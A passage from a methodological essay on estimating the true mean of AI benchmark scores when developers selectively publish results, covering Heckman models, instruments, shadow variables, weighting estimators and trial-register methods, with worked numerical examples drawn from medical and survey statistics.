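Pan (2023), in *On semiparametric estimation of the intercept of the sample selection model*, studies how to estimate the intercept without assuming normal errors. The usual approach, "identification at infinity", relies on results that were almost certain to be published, because the bias term approaches zero as the probability of publication approaches 1. The estimate averages over a small fraction of the data, which shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, and it can depend heavily on the cutoff the analyst chooses. Pan gives a principled way to choose that cutoff. To use this approach in AI reporting, the analyst would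 first have to find results that developers were almost certain to publish regardless of what they showed.

Medical statisticians have applied Heckman's model to a problem much closer to this one, the selective publication of clinical trials. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a trial's chance of publication depends on its precision and result. Earlier researchers found the model's parameters hard to estimate together, even though precision in that model affects publication without affecting the average treatment effect. Many analysts therefore fix some parameters at assumed values and see how much the estimate changes.

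### What a publication instrument adds

A publication instrument is a variable that affects whether a result is published but not the result itself. In Heckman's model it appears in W but not in X, so it changes λ without changing the expected score. The analyst therefore no longer has to rely on curvature to detect the bias.

Sun and colleagues describe a household survey in Mochudi, Botswana, in which about 19% of the adults contacted had no final HIV status, mostly because they declined a test. The survey team sent out interviewers at random, possibly within administrative regions. An experienced interviewer may persuade more people to take the test but cannot change whether they have HIV, so the interviewer's experience is a plausible instrument.

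Suppose chance decided whether each of the 200 AI results was considered for an announcement with plenty of space or for one with a strict page limit, and that each group has 50 high and 50 low scores. With plenty of space, developers publish high scores with probability 0.96 and low ones with probability 0.36. Under the page limit, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.24. The public sees 48 high and 18 low scores from the first group and 42 high and 12 low from the second, which gives the same totals as before, 90 and 30. The published means are 69.1 and 71.1. Since chance formed the groups, their true means should be equal, so the higher published mean in the group with less space is evidence of self-censoring. An instrument such as the page limit allows the test that Molenberghs and colleagues ruled out for the data alone, but it requires the added assumption that page limits are unrelated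 to scores.

The instrument still does not determine the mean. Each group of 100 results could contain anywhere from 48 to 82 high scores, so the overall mean could be anything from 59.2 to 72.8, a range barely narrower than before. In both papers, Sun and colleagues count six unknowns and five equations when the outcome and the instrument each take two values, so an analyst has to add a further restriction on how the instrument and the score combine.

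One possible restriction is that extra space raises every publication probability by the same amount. This is true in the example, where the amount is 0.12, and the equations then have a single solution of 50 high scores in each group and a mean of 60. In their 2016 paper, Sun and colleagues show that the solution is also unique if the instrument instead multiplies the odds of publication by the same factor for high and low scores. With the same published data, this restriction gives about 57.5 high scores in each group and a mean of 63. Both solutions reproduce every published count exactly. Chen and colleagues likewise object that using a randomised incentive to report an outcome as an instrument requires a restriction that is untestable and may be unrealistic.

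A gap of 3 points is much smaller than the original bias of 10, so a good instrument would be useful even if the last step remained a guess, though finding one is the harder task.

### Evidence with and without an instrument

In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) measured how much difference an instrument makes, using simulated data for which the truth is known. The outcome depends on one covariate plus random error, and about half of the points are observed. Points with high covariate values are less likely to be observed, as are points with unfavourable errors when ρ is positive. Howe trained neural networks on the observed points and checked their predictions in the poorly observed region against fresh data. If a method estimates its uncertainty correctly, its 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the new outcomes.

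With ρ at 0.9 and an instrument available, the intervals from an uncorrected group of networks had 64.4% coverage. Its predictions were too high by 0.441 on average, nearly the standard deviation of the random error (0.5). Heckman's two-step correction raised coverage to 88.9% and cut the bias to 0.002. Fitting both equations at once gave 89.1% coverage and estimated ρ at 0.90, the true value.

Without the instrument, the two-step method's intervals contained only 40.3% of the outcomes, and its bias was 0.778. The joint fit had a bias of 0.582 and estimated ρ at 0.14. Its intervals contained 84.7% of the outcomes, but only because they had become very wide, so someone who checked coverage alone would have judged the correction nearly sound. The simulated errors were normal, as the correction assumes, so real data could easily give worse results.

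Howe also fitted the model to actual benchmark scores, from a saved copy of Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers until it closed in 2025. For each kind of task, Howe used the eight datasets on which papers most often reported results. The model's first equation predicted a method's score on a dataset from its scores on the others. The second used the same information to predict whether the paper reported a score, so the model had no instrument, meaning a variable that affects whether a score is reported but does not directly affect the score itself.

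In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation between the unseen influences on publication and those on the score was exactly plus or minus one, the limit of what is possible. This is a well-known symptom of a model that the data cannot determine, though taken literally it would mean that the two sets of influences are the same. Even the direction of the bias varied among the remaining fits. The correlation was 0.87 for two versions of the ImageNet image-recognition test, as if researchers reported results that were better than expected, and −0.90 for machine translation, as if they preferred to report disappointing ones.

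Neither figure measures selective reporting. The tables combine different metrics and very different papers, and their blanks are as ambiguous as those in other public records. Howe presents the exercise as a caution and suggests two possible instruments: the page limits of journals and conferences, and the release dates of datasets.

Page limits look more promising for academic papers than for AI companies, which decide how long their own system cards will be. A company with good results on many tests may also write a longer announcement, and length would then be related to the scores. A benchmark released a week before a model is less likely to appear in the model's announcement, but newer benchmarks also tend to be harder, and their questions are less likely to have leaked into the training data. Both differences affect the score directly, which an instrument must not do. A randomised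 incentive would avoid these problems. For instance, the maintainer of a public index could offer a randomly chosen half of developers a reward for submitting all their results.

### Weights that use the score and weights that do not

One of Howe's findings seems to contradict the identity behind weighting. Howe gave an inverse-probability-weighted method the exact probabilities of observation, taken from the program that generated the data, and it did worse than no correction. Its intervals covered 43.1% of outcomes, and its bias was 0.678. Howe concludes that no reweighting can recover the truth in such cases, even with exact probabilities.

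The probabilities were exact, but they were conditioned only on the covariate and the instrument, not on the outcome. These weights correct for which sorts of points are missing, but not for the better-than-expected results among those that remain. That distortion is greatest in the poorly observed region, so giving more weight to points from that region made the estimate worse.

The same thing happens in the running example. Developers published 72 of the 100 results from strong models and 48 of the 100 from weak ones, so the exact publication probabilities given a model's strength are 0.72 and 0.48. Weighting by the inverses of these probabilities makes each group count equally and gives 68.75, the same as averaging the two group means. Weighting by the inverses of the exact probabilities given the score, 0.9 and 0.3, gives 60. Howe's conclusion holds for weights that depend only on covariates,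 which most practitioners use, as do Kawano and colleagues for volunteer surveys. The conclusion does not hold for weights that also depend on the outcome, provided that positivity is satisfied.

Such weights can still make the estimate unstable. In Howe's simulation with ρ at 0.9, a point whose outcome equals its expected value can have a 5% chance of being observed given its covariate and instrument, but a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 given its outcome as well. If that point were observed, it would count as more than 10,000 points, so the estimate would depend heavily on whether it appeared.

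Publication probabilities given the score are also harder to estimate than those given the covariates. With covariates, an analyst can fit a standard logistic regression to all results, published and withheld, but a regression on the score would require the scores of the withheld results. Sun and colleagues instead look for probabilities that make the weighted published results match totals known for the full set. The equation 90/p1 + 30/p0 = 200 is one such condition, but the example needs a second equation to solve for p1 and p0. A shadow variable is related to the score but doesn't affect the decision to publish once the score is known, and it can supply the second equation.

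## Weights from a variable that predicts the score but not its publication

A shadow variable can supply the missing equation only if outsiders can see it for every result, published or withheld. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) note in *On varieties of doubly robust estimators under missingness not at random* that the variable may be a proxy for the outcome or a mismeasured version of it.

Medical statisticians have found plausible examples. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024), the missing variable is how much patients drink and the shadow variable is alcoholic hepatitis. Long-term drinking is one of the main causes of the disease. Doctors diagnose the disease from laboratory data, and the diagnosis should not directly affect whether patients report their drinking. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing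 Data* (2025) gives the example of a Connecticut study of children's mental health in which some teachers' assessments were missing. Parents' reports on the same children could serve as the shadow variable.

### Solving for the publication probabilities

In the invented example, a model's strength is a valid shadow variable, because strong models get more of the high scores but developers apply the same publication rule to both kinds of model. Suppose an outsider knows that developers ran 100 tests on each kind. The 63 high and 9 low scores published for strong models must then stand for 100 results, and so must the 27 high and 21 low scores published for weak models:

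63/p1 + 9/p0 = 100

27/p1 + 21/p0 = 100.

Only p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.3 satisfy both equations, and weighting by their inverses gives the true mean of 60.

Averaging the means of the strong and weak groups removed only 1.25 of the 10 points of bias. This method uses the same data as the two equations but assumes that publication does not depend on the score within each group. The two equations instead assume that, for a given score, publication does not depend on the group.

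A second method gives the same answer without solving for the probabilities. If developers ignore a model's strength once they know the score, strong models should make up the same share of published high scores as of all high scores, and likewise for low scores. Strong models account for 70% of the published high scores (63 of 90), 30% of the published low ones (9 of 30), and half of all the tests run. If h is the share of all results that are high, then 0.7h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.5, which gives h = 0.5 and a mean of 60. In the thesis version of their work, Chen and colleagues call this the matrix inversion method and prove that it is equivalent to solving for the weights.

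Both calculations require some knowledge of the withheld results, but for the Hájek estimator it is enough to know that developers ran equally many tests on strong and weak models. The left sides of the two equations must then be equal, which gives p1 = 3 × p0, and the estimator needs only this selection ratio of 3. The equality must hold for tests run, not for cells in a public table. If the outsider mistook ten tests that nobody ran on weak models for withheld results, the second total would be 110 instead of 100, and the estimate would fall to 57.6.

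Estimating the weights also reduces precision. If developers decide on each result independently, the standard error in the example is about 3.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the Hájek estimator when the probabilities are known.

### Relevance, exclusion and completeness

Chen and colleagues state two conditions. With S for the shadow variable, they are:

- S1 (relevance): among published results with the same covariates X, S and the score Y are dependent.
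- S2 (exclusion): among results with the same score and covariates, S and the publication indicator R are independent.

An analyst can check S1 on the published results but generally can't check S2, because that requires grouping the withheld results by scores that nobody outside the company has seen.

An analyst cannot check S2 by testing whether the shadow variable predicts publication, because a valid shadow variable can predict publication through the score. In the example, developers published 72% of the results from strong models and 48% of those from weak ones, but exclusion holds exactly. Strong models' results are published more often only because they are more often high. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found the same thing in simulated data. Valid shadow variables predicted which outcomes were observed, and those that predicted the outcome better also predicted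 observation more strongly.

Analysts therefore have to argue for exclusion from what they know about the subject, and the arguments vary in quality. *Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding from Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Zheng, 2023) uses political knowledge as the shadow variable for a follow-up survey that asked constituents whether officials care about them. But people who know a lot about politics may be more willing to answer a political survey, whatever their opinion of officials, which would violate exclusion.

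The method also needs completeness, which means that the shadow variable must carry enough information to tell every possible publication rule from every other. In symbols, if a function h(Y, X) of the score and covariates averages zero among published results at every value of S and X, then h must itself be zero. (The footnote in which Chen and colleagues define completeness lets h depend on the shadow variable instead of the covariates. Read literally, that version fails whenever results with the same shadow value have different scores.)

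The example has two possible scores and two kinds of model, so there are two unknown probabilities and two equations. If some results scored 60, there would be a third unknown but still only two equations. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes that completeness can fail when the shadow variable takes fewer values than the outcome. It drops the condition and therefore gets a range of answers instead of one. Benchmark scores can take dozens of values, so a label of "strong" or "weak" would not be enough. An analyst would need a finer measure of strength or an assumed formula for how publication depends on the score.

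Even when all the conditions hold, a weak relationship between the shadow variable and the score makes the estimated mean very imprecise. If strong models had 55 high scores out of 100 and weak models 45, the two equations would be nearly the same, and the standard error of the estimated mean would rise from 3.6 points to about 16. Weak relationships also affected confidence intervals in Bücker's simulations. When the correlation between the shadow variable and the unexplained part of the outcome was only 0.05, the usual 95% interval for the effect of the outcome on its own observation covered the truth in about 90% to 92% of samples. A more robust interval had the right coverage, but with 500 observations it had finite limits in only 1.8% of samples. In the rest, the interval included arbitrarily strong self-censoring in at least one direction.

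### The estimator of Chen, Malinsky and Bhattacharya

Chen and colleagues try to estimate a causal effect, which is harder than estimating a mean. They imagine a study of whether a sex education programme increases condom use. People choose whether to enrol, and some decline to answer a later survey because of what their answer would be.

They draw the assumptions as a graph, with arrows running from causes to effects. The central path is

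A → Y → R,

where A is enrolment, Y is condom use and R shows whether the person reports it. The arrow from Y to R is the self-censoring. Background variables, some of them unobserved, may affect all three. A randomly assigned incentive to answer, I, may affect R and nothing else. Chen and colleagues take the example of an automated telephone interview, which in an earlier study got more answers to sensitive questions than a human interviewer did.

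The treatment A is also the shadow variable. It satisfies relevance because it affects the outcome. Exclusion requires that A have no direct effect on R and that the chosen covariates X block every other connection between A and R. X must also remove confounding, meaning differences between people who enrol and people who don't that would affect condom use regardless of enrolment. Covariates that meet one of these requirements may not meet the other.

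The next step is to write the publication probability in a form that separates self-censoring from everything else:

P(R = 1 | Y, X) = π₀(X) / [π₀(X) + η(Y, X)(1 − π₀(X))].

Here π₀(X) is the publication probability at a reference score. The odds ratio η(Y, X) is the odds of withholding a score of Y divided by the odds of withholding the reference score. If η is 1 for every score, there is no self-censoring. In the example, with 40 as the reference score, π₀ is 0.3 and the odds of withholding are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. For a score of 80 the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is 1/21 of the odds for a 40. With η = 1/21, the formula gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/21) = 0.9, which is the publication probability for a score of 80.

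With real data, π₀ and η are unknown functions. Chen and colleagues prove identification without assuming any particular shape for them, but in practice they use simple formulas. They model π₀ as a logistic function of k covariates with coefficients β₁ to βₖ, and η as exp(γY). This leaves k + 1 unknown numbers, which they find by solving k + 1 estimating equations of the form

E[(R / P(R = 1 | Y, X) − 1) × h] = 0,

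where h is any variable known for both published and withheld results. Each equation requires the weighted published results to reproduce the total of h over all results. If h is 1 for strong models and 0 for weak ones, it becomes 63/p1 + 9/p0 = 100.

Finally, Chen and colleagues estimate the mean outcome if everyone received treatment a as

E[ R × 1(A = a) × Y / ( P(R = 1 | Y, X) × P(A = a | X) ) ],

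where 1(A = a) is 1 for people who received that treatment and 0 for everyone else. The weight is a product. Its first part makes up for people who did not answer, and its second part makes up for the uneven enrolment. Someone with a 0.3 chance of answering and a 0.25 chance of receiving that treatment would count as about 13 people. To keep such weights from growing too large, Chen and colleagues raise any probability below 0.01 to 0.01.

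Estimating a plain mean requires only the response weights, because the target mean in AI reporting is an average of scores that already exist and there is no treatment to adjust for. The second factor in the product would matter for a causal question, such as whether a new training method raises scores when developers use it mainly on their strongest models.

The last estimating equation, as Chen and colleagues print it, does not use the differences in the shadow variable between observations. In the first k equations, h is each covariate in turn. In the last, which should bring in the shadow variable, they set h to the mean of A. Because the mean is the same for every observation, this equation requires only that the weights add up to the total number of observations. This matters because, as Bücker explains for a very similar system, only the equation containing the shadow variable makes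 it possible to distinguish whether publication depends on the outcome itself or merely on what the covariates predict about it.

The printed system can still have a solution because the formula for π₀ has no intercept. The formula therefore fixes the publication probability at 0.5 for a result with the reference score and all covariates at zero. This arbitrary assumption supplies the constraint that the shadow variable should supply. If an analyst applied the recipe to the 200 results without covariates, p0 would be 0.5 regardless of how strong the models were. The equation 90/p1 + 30/0.5 = 200 would then give a p1 of about 0.64 and a mean of 68.

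This may be only a notation error, since the thesis uses the shadow variable itself in its proof that the method works. But the thesis also prints the mean in its practical procedure, and describes the accompanying Python program as solving that system. If the program follows the text, the published simulations would not reveal the problem, because the publication probabilities in the simulated data have no intercept either. Applying the method to AI scores requires the shadow variable itself in the last equation.

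### Solving for weights directly, or doing without them

*Longitudinal causal inference under informative missingness using the self-censoring model* (Díaz, 2026) avoids some of these steps. It deals with repeated measurements, such as those in health records, which contain a patient's blood pressure only for the days when the patient saw a doctor. Patients often go because they are ill, so the values affect whether anyone records them. Díaz solves directly for the inverse of the probability of observation, without first estimating the probability or the odds. In the earlier example, this means finding weights w1 and w0 that satisfy 0.63w1 + 0.09w0 = 1 and 0.27w1 + 0.21w0 = 1, which are the original equations divided by 100. This helps more when the weight is an unknown curve, because machine learning methods can then estimate it without a fixed formula such as exp(γY).

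The method could in principle suit a developer that tests successive versions of a model and reports only some of the results. But Díaz assumes that the first round of measurements is complete, as it is when patients enter a study at a doctor's visit, and AI models have no comparable first round.

If only the mean is of interest, an analyst may not need to know the weights at all. *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021) shows that a shadow variable can identify a mean even when it cannot identify the full distribution of the outcome. The idea is to give each kind of model a stand-in score that is right on average for every true score. Strong models account for 70% of the published high scores and 30% of the published low ones, so the stand-ins s (strong) and w (weak) must satisfy

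0.7s + 0.3w = 80

0.3s + 0.7w = 40.

The solution is s = 110 and w = 10. The stand-ins only have to be right on average, so 110 is acceptable even though no model could score that on a percentage scale. The published scores add up to 8,400. Developers withheld 28 results from strong models and 52 from weak ones, and the stand-ins for these results add 28 × 110 + 52 × 10 = 3,600. Dividing the total of 12,000 by 200 gives an average of 60.

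Now suppose that some results scored 60 and that strong models account for half of the published scores of 60. The weights are unknown, because two equations cannot determine three publication probabilities. The mean is still determined, because the stand-ins also average to the score here (0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 10 = 60). An analyst can check whether such stand-ins exist from the published scores alone. If strong models accounted for 60% of the published scores of 60, no pair of stand-ins would fit all three scores, and this method could not determine the mean.

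The approach still relies on the exclusion assumption that withheld and published results with the same score come from the same mix of models. It can also be unstable. In Bücker's simulations with 500 observations and a correlation of 0.05, a simple version had a typical error of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for ignoring the missing data.

### When exclusion fails

The table below shows the estimate in the invented example when developers do consider the model's strength in deciding whether to publish. In every row, the true mean is 60 and the analyst solves the same two equations, using the number of scores published under that row's rule.

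| Departure from the original rule | Estimated p1 | Estimated p0 | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.300 | 60.0 |
| Weak models' high scores published at 0.7 | 0.945 | 0.270 | 57.8 |
| Weak models' low scores published at 0.2 | 1.278 | 0.178 | 54.1 |
| Low scores published at 0.2 for strong models, 0.4 for weak | 0.728 | 0.445 | 64.7 |

In the second row, developers are less willing to publish high scores from weak models. The estimated probabilities look reasonable, and the data give no sign that the corrected mean is 2.2 points too low. It is still closer to the truth than the uncorrected mean of 69.5.

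The third row gives an impossible publication probability, above 1, because it implies that 90 published high scores came from only 70 results. In a large dataset, this would show that one of the assumptions was wrong. With only 200 results, it is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would push the estimate of p1 above 1 in roughly three samples out of ten even if exclusion held exactly.

The last row is perhaps the most realistic. A score of 40 is more embarrassing to a developer when it comes from a flagship model than from a small, cheap one, so the developer may judge each score against what it expected from that model. Weighting then removes only about half of the bias, and both probabilities again look plausible.

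Exclusion can also fail when nobody at the company considers the model's strength in deciding what to publish. Suppose a developer puts extra effort into a particular test because it plans to feature that test in its announcement. The effort raises the score and makes publication more likely. Among models with high scores, weak ones are more likely than strong ones to have had this extra effort, so their results would be published more often. An analyst could correct for this only by measuring the effort.

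### A test using a randomised incentive

Chen and colleagues propose a way to test exclusion indirectly, and this is their main contribution. They do not use the randomised incentive as an instrument to estimate the weights. They use it to check whether the treatment is a valid shadow variable. The procedure looks for a set of covariates X, and one additional background variable W, that pass four tests:

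- C1: the incentive I is related to publication R.
- C2: among published results with the same score and the same X, the shadow variable A is unrelated to I.
- C3: W is related to R, given X.
- C4: W is unrelated to R, given both X and A.

C1 checks that the incentive works. C2, the main test of exclusion, uses only published results, so the analyst knows all the scores. C3 and C4 mainly check that X removes confounding, which matters for estimating a causal effect but not a plain mean. But the proof also relies on them to rule out some hidden links between A and R.

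C2 works because variables that affect publication can become associated with each other among the published results. Suppose developers were offered a reward for publishing a random half of their results, and each half contains 100 low scores, 30 of them from strong models. Suppose also that exclusion fails, so that without a reward developers publish strong models' low scores with probability 0.2 and weak models' low scores with probability 0.1. In the unrewarded half, the public sees 6 low scores from strong models and 7 from weak ones, so the strong models' share is 46%. If the reward raises both probabilities by 0.2, the public sees 12 and 21 in the rewarded half, and the share is 36%. The difference shows that strength affects publication directly. If exclusion held, the two shares would be equal apart from chance.

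The test can pass even when exclusion fails. If the reward doubled both probabilities instead, the public would see 12 and 14 in the rewarded half, strong models would again account for 46%, and C2 would pass. Chen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming "faithfulness", which means that variables in the data are unrelated only when the graph implies it, never because effects happen to cancel. But a reward could plausibly multiply every publication probability by about the same factor, especially if developers rarely publish low scores.

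At each sample size, Chen and colleagues simulated 200 trials in which a valid set of covariates existed and 200 in which none did, either because the treatment affected publication directly or because they had hidden a necessary covariate. They report a sensitivity of 0.011 with 500 observations and 0.930 with 10,000. These figures match the share of the test's approvals that were correct, and the reported "specificity" matches the share of its rejections that were correct. Sensitivity normally means the share of valid cases that a test finds, which with 200 trials has to be a multiple of 0.005, and 0.011 is not. The counts in the last two columns reproduce every reported figure.

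| Observations | Reported sensitivity | Reported specificity | Valid set found (of 200) | Invalid set approved (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.011 | 0.350 | 1 | 93 |
| 2,500 | 0.577 | 0.556 | 97 | 71 |
| 5,000 | 0.812 | 0.818 | 164 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 185 | 14 |

With 500 observations, nearly all of the procedure's approvals are wrong. With 10,000, it is fairly reliable, and the estimates of the causal effect are close to the truth. These results come from data that satisfy the method's assumptions and have only four background variables. Part of the difficulty is finding the right covariates, so an analyst who already knew them would need fewer observations to carry out C2 alone.

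### Candidate shadow variables for AI scores

Bücker's work on consumer credit suggests why good shadow variables may be rare. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so repayment is missing for everyone it rejects. A shadow variable here must predict repayment but not have affected the lending decision. But the bank looked for characteristics that predict repayment and used them to decide whom to lend to.

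Bücker screened all 13 characteristics recorded in 9,780 applications to a German bank for a usable shadow variable. Four had no detectable effect on the bank's decision, but they hardly predicted default. The only strong predictor of default, the credit bureau score, was also one of the strongest influences on the decision. An earlier analysis of the same data, which Bücker co-wrote, had used the number of months at the current address because it seemed irrelevant to the decision, but it was also irrelevant to default. As a result, good applicants' odds of acceptance could have been anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times those of bad applicants. Data on 1.8 million applications to the online lender Lending Club had no usable shadow variable either.

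Exclusion is more plausible for AI scores than for loans. A bank has to decide whether to lend before it knows the outcome, so it relies on predictors, whereas an AI developer has already seen the score when it decides whether to publish. Exclusion could still fail if developers have other reasons to consider a model's strength.

An independent index of model strength is the most obvious candidate. It would predict most scores well and take many different values, which helps with completeness. But developers can read a public index, and they have their own opinion of how strong each model is. If they judge scores against expectations, or write longer system cards for their flagship models, exclusion fails. Computing the index after the release would not solve this, because it would still reflect the strength that the developer already knew about.

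The Epoch Capabilities Index is based partly on scores that developers report, so publishing a result can change the index. An index used as a shadow variable should use only independent runs and exclude the test whose scores are being corrected.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, also predicts scores. Developers fix it before they see any results, so a good or bad score cannot affect it. But a shadow variable has to be known for every result, and developers do not always disclose compute. A developer that spent a lot of money training a model also has more at stake in how it presents the results. Compute may be more useful for comparing models from the same developer and period, where publicity budgets differ less, but compute would also vary less, which weakens its relevance as a predictor of scores.

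Scores on other tests are probably the strongest predictors, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They are also the most likely to violate exclusion. The people who choose what goes into an announcement see all the scores together, and they have less reason to include a mediocre coding score when the model has excellent mathematics results. Developers may also withhold the other scores, and a score that is missing for some models can't serve as a shadow variable. Scores from an outside tester that covers every model would have no missing values, but they would still be likely to violate exclusion because they would be related to the internal scores that the developer saw.

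In all these cases, the analyst should also include release date as a covariate. If models become stronger over the years while companies become more or less open, strength and publication will be related for reasons unrelated to any particular score. Differences between companies can have the same effect, so the analyst should account for them too. But each added covariate leaves fewer comparable results with different values of the shadow variable.

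*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* recommends a sensitivity analysis to see how much the results change with the choice of shadow variable. For example, an analyst could compare the estimate obtained using an index with the one obtained using compute. If the estimates clearly disagree, at least one is wrong. They could also agree and both be wrong in the same direction, because a developer that favours its flagship models when publishing scores favours models with high values of both the index and compute.

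### Incentives to publish and the number of independent decisions

The randomised-incentive test could at least show whether one of these candidates is badly wrong, if someone could offer an incentive. The maintainer of a public index could offer computing credits or a free independent audit for publishing individual results drawn at random from the tests developers say they have run, rather than rewarding a random half of developers. The offer would have to come after the test, because developers might otherwise prepare their models specially for the rewarded tests, and the incentive would affect the scores. The maintainer would also need to know which tests the developers ran, since C1 compares publication rates with and without the reward.

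The incentive must have a detectable effect, but it need not persuade everyone, and Chen and colleagues note that it need not even push everyone in the same direction. Computing credits that would appeal to a university laboratory would hardly influence a company with billions in revenue that wants to hide an embarrassing safety result. A requirement from a regulator or a large customer to publish randomly selected results would be a much stronger incentive.

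A further problem is the number of separate decisions. The simulations used thousands of independent observations, but only 11 developers were behind the 139 model releases of 2025 that Baack and colleagues examined. One communications team may apply the same policy to hundreds of results, and those results then provide little more information than a few would. Survey statisticians use a simple formula for this. If n results come in equal groups of m, and the decisions within a group have correlation r, the effective sample size is about

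n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If eight developers produced 25 results each and r were 0.2, the 200 results would carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. More results from the same developers would not help much, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of developers divided by r. With 11 developers, that limit is 55 if r is 0.2 and 220 if r is only 0.05, both far below the 10,000 observations at which the incentive test became reliable.

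Unequal weights cause a further loss of precision. Bücker uses a standard measure of effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example it is 200² / (90/0.9² + 30/0.3²) = 90, so the 120 published results give about as much precision as 90 equally weighted ones, even if every decision is independent. An ordinary standard error, which ignores the shared decisions, would make the corrected mean look much more certain than it is.

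Randomising the incentive separately for each result, rather than for each developer, would avoid part of this loss. The test would then compare results with and without the incentive from the same developer, so a developer's general tendency to publish more or less would largely cancel out. However, a developer that published one poor result for the reward might omit another from the same announcement to compensate. The results without the incentive would then no longer show what the developer would have published if no incentive had been offered.

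## Weights from registers and independent re-tests

A register lists a developer's tests before anyone knows the results, so it includes tests the developer never publishes. Medicine already has registers of clinical trials. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition for publishing a trial in its member journals, so reviewers can now find many unpublished trials. *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (Huang, Morikawa and colleagues, 2021) used these registers to estimate publication probabilities.

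### Publication probabilities from trial registers

A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials of the same treatment. For each published trial, the analyst knows the estimated effect y, its standard error σ and the number of patients n. For an unpublished trial, the register gives only the planned number of patients, and Huang and colleagues assume that the trial enrolled that many.

They also assume that publication depends on the test statistic t = y/σ, which is the number of standard errors between the estimated effect and zero. A value beyond about 2 conventionally counts as statistically significant, and significant results are easier to publish. One of their formulas for the publication probability is

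π = exp(β₀ + β₁t) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁t)).

If β₁ is zero, the result has no influence on publication. A second formula, the probit, uses the cumulative normal curve instead: π = Φ(β₀ + β₁t). Two simpler formulas have only one unknown number each, but they imply that researchers publish every trial when the result doesn't matter, so they can't account for trials that go unpublished for reasons unrelated to the result.

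With two unknown numbers, the analyst needs two equations:

Σ (1 − R/π) = 0

Σ (1 − R/π) × √n = 0,

where both sums run over all registered trials and R is again the publication indicator. These have the same form as the estimating equations of Chen and colleagues, with h equal to 1 and then to √n. The weighted published trials must therefore match both the number of registered trials and their total of √n.

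The pooled mean is then

Σ (w × R × y/π) / Σ (w × R/π), with w = 1/(σ² + τ²).

Here w is the usual meta-analysis weight, which gives precise trials more influence, and τ² is the variance of the true effect across trials. Without w, this would be the Hájek estimator.

Sample size serves here as a shadow variable. A trial's standard error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so a large trial of an effective drug tends to have a higher t than a small one. The method also requires that trials with the same t have the same chance of publication whatever their size, a condition called exclusion. This is doubtful because large trials are expensive and well known, so their organisers may publish even disappointing results. The medical version of Heckman's model lets a trial's precision affect publication directly. Huang and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary and recommend comparing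 the results of several publication formulas.

### Performance in simulations and on real trials

The true effect in the simulations was a log-odds ratio of −0.50, so the treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by about 39%. The table shows results for when the effect varied most between trials (τ = 0.3) and publication followed the probit formula, which left about a quarter of the trials unpublished. The coverage figures are for 95% intervals.

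| Method | Mean estimate, 15 trials | Coverage | Mean estimate, 100 trials | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.627 | 79.0% | −0.620 | 23.1% |
| Weighting, correct formula | −0.538 | 91.3% | −0.507 | 97.8% |
| Weighting, wrong formula | −0.560 | 89.3% | −0.549 | 85.1% |
| Older method without register data on trial size | −0.564 | 37.3% | −0.518 | 44.0% |

Without a correction, coverage is much worse with 100 trials than with 15, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Weighting with the correct formula removes almost all of the bias when there are 100 trials. Assuming the logistic formula when the probit is true removes about three-fifths of it.

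The coverage figures for weighting come from bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeating the analysis on many simulated copies of the data. With 100 trials and the correct formula, the standard large-sample intervals had an average width of 1.93, nearly four times the size of the effect, while the bootstrap intervals averaged 0.25. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the bootstrap. But their version draws new effects for the published trials from the fitted distribution of all trials and does not apply the publication rule again, so it does not imitate the selection process, and the case for it rests on its performance in these simulations.

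Huang and colleagues tested four correction formulas on real data from antidepressant trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had registered 73 trials of 12 drugs, and 50 of the trials were published. Its files also held the results of the other 23, so the pooled effect of all the trials is known. That effect was 0.344 standard deviations of the symptom scores, while the published trials alone gave 0.409. Using only the published results and the sizes of the unpublished trials, the formulas gave estimates between 0.330 and 0.339. The correction removed the whole excess of 0.065 and slightly more.

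It estimated the publication probabilities less accurately. The probit fit from the register gave a trial with a t of 1 a 49% chance of publication and one with a t of 2 a 95% chance. A fit to all 73 results gave 25% and 80%. With so few trials, chance could explain much of the difference.

The method can also fail in small samples. In a meta-analysis of the blood thinner clopidogrel, with 12 published and 3 unpublished trials, three formulas moved the odds ratio from 0.622 to between 0.648 and 0.666. The two-parameter logistic formula gave a nearly flat publication curve and an odds ratio of 0.625, so it made almost no correction. An AI benchmark with reported scores from only a dozen developers would have the same problem.

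Medical reviewers often compare several drugs at once by combining trials of each drug against a placebo with trials of one drug against another. Huang, Zhou and Hattori extended the method to these networks of trials in *Publication bias adjustment in network meta-analysis* (2024). They divided each published trial's contribution to the log-likelihood by its publication probability, then found the drug effects that maximise the total. Each type of comparison can have its own publication rule.

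One test of the weighting used 97 studies of two antidepressants, 69 of them published. Earlier researchers had obtained the results of 22 of the 28 unpublished studies, and adding these lowered the log-odds ratio for paroxetine against placebo from 0.594 to 0.503. The weighted estimates, made without those results, ranged from 0.488 to 0.535. For fluvoxamine, the added results lowered the log-odds ratio from 0.411 to 0.348, but the weighted estimates ranged from 0.213 to 0.307, so every formula overcorrected. The ranking of the drugs stayed the same.

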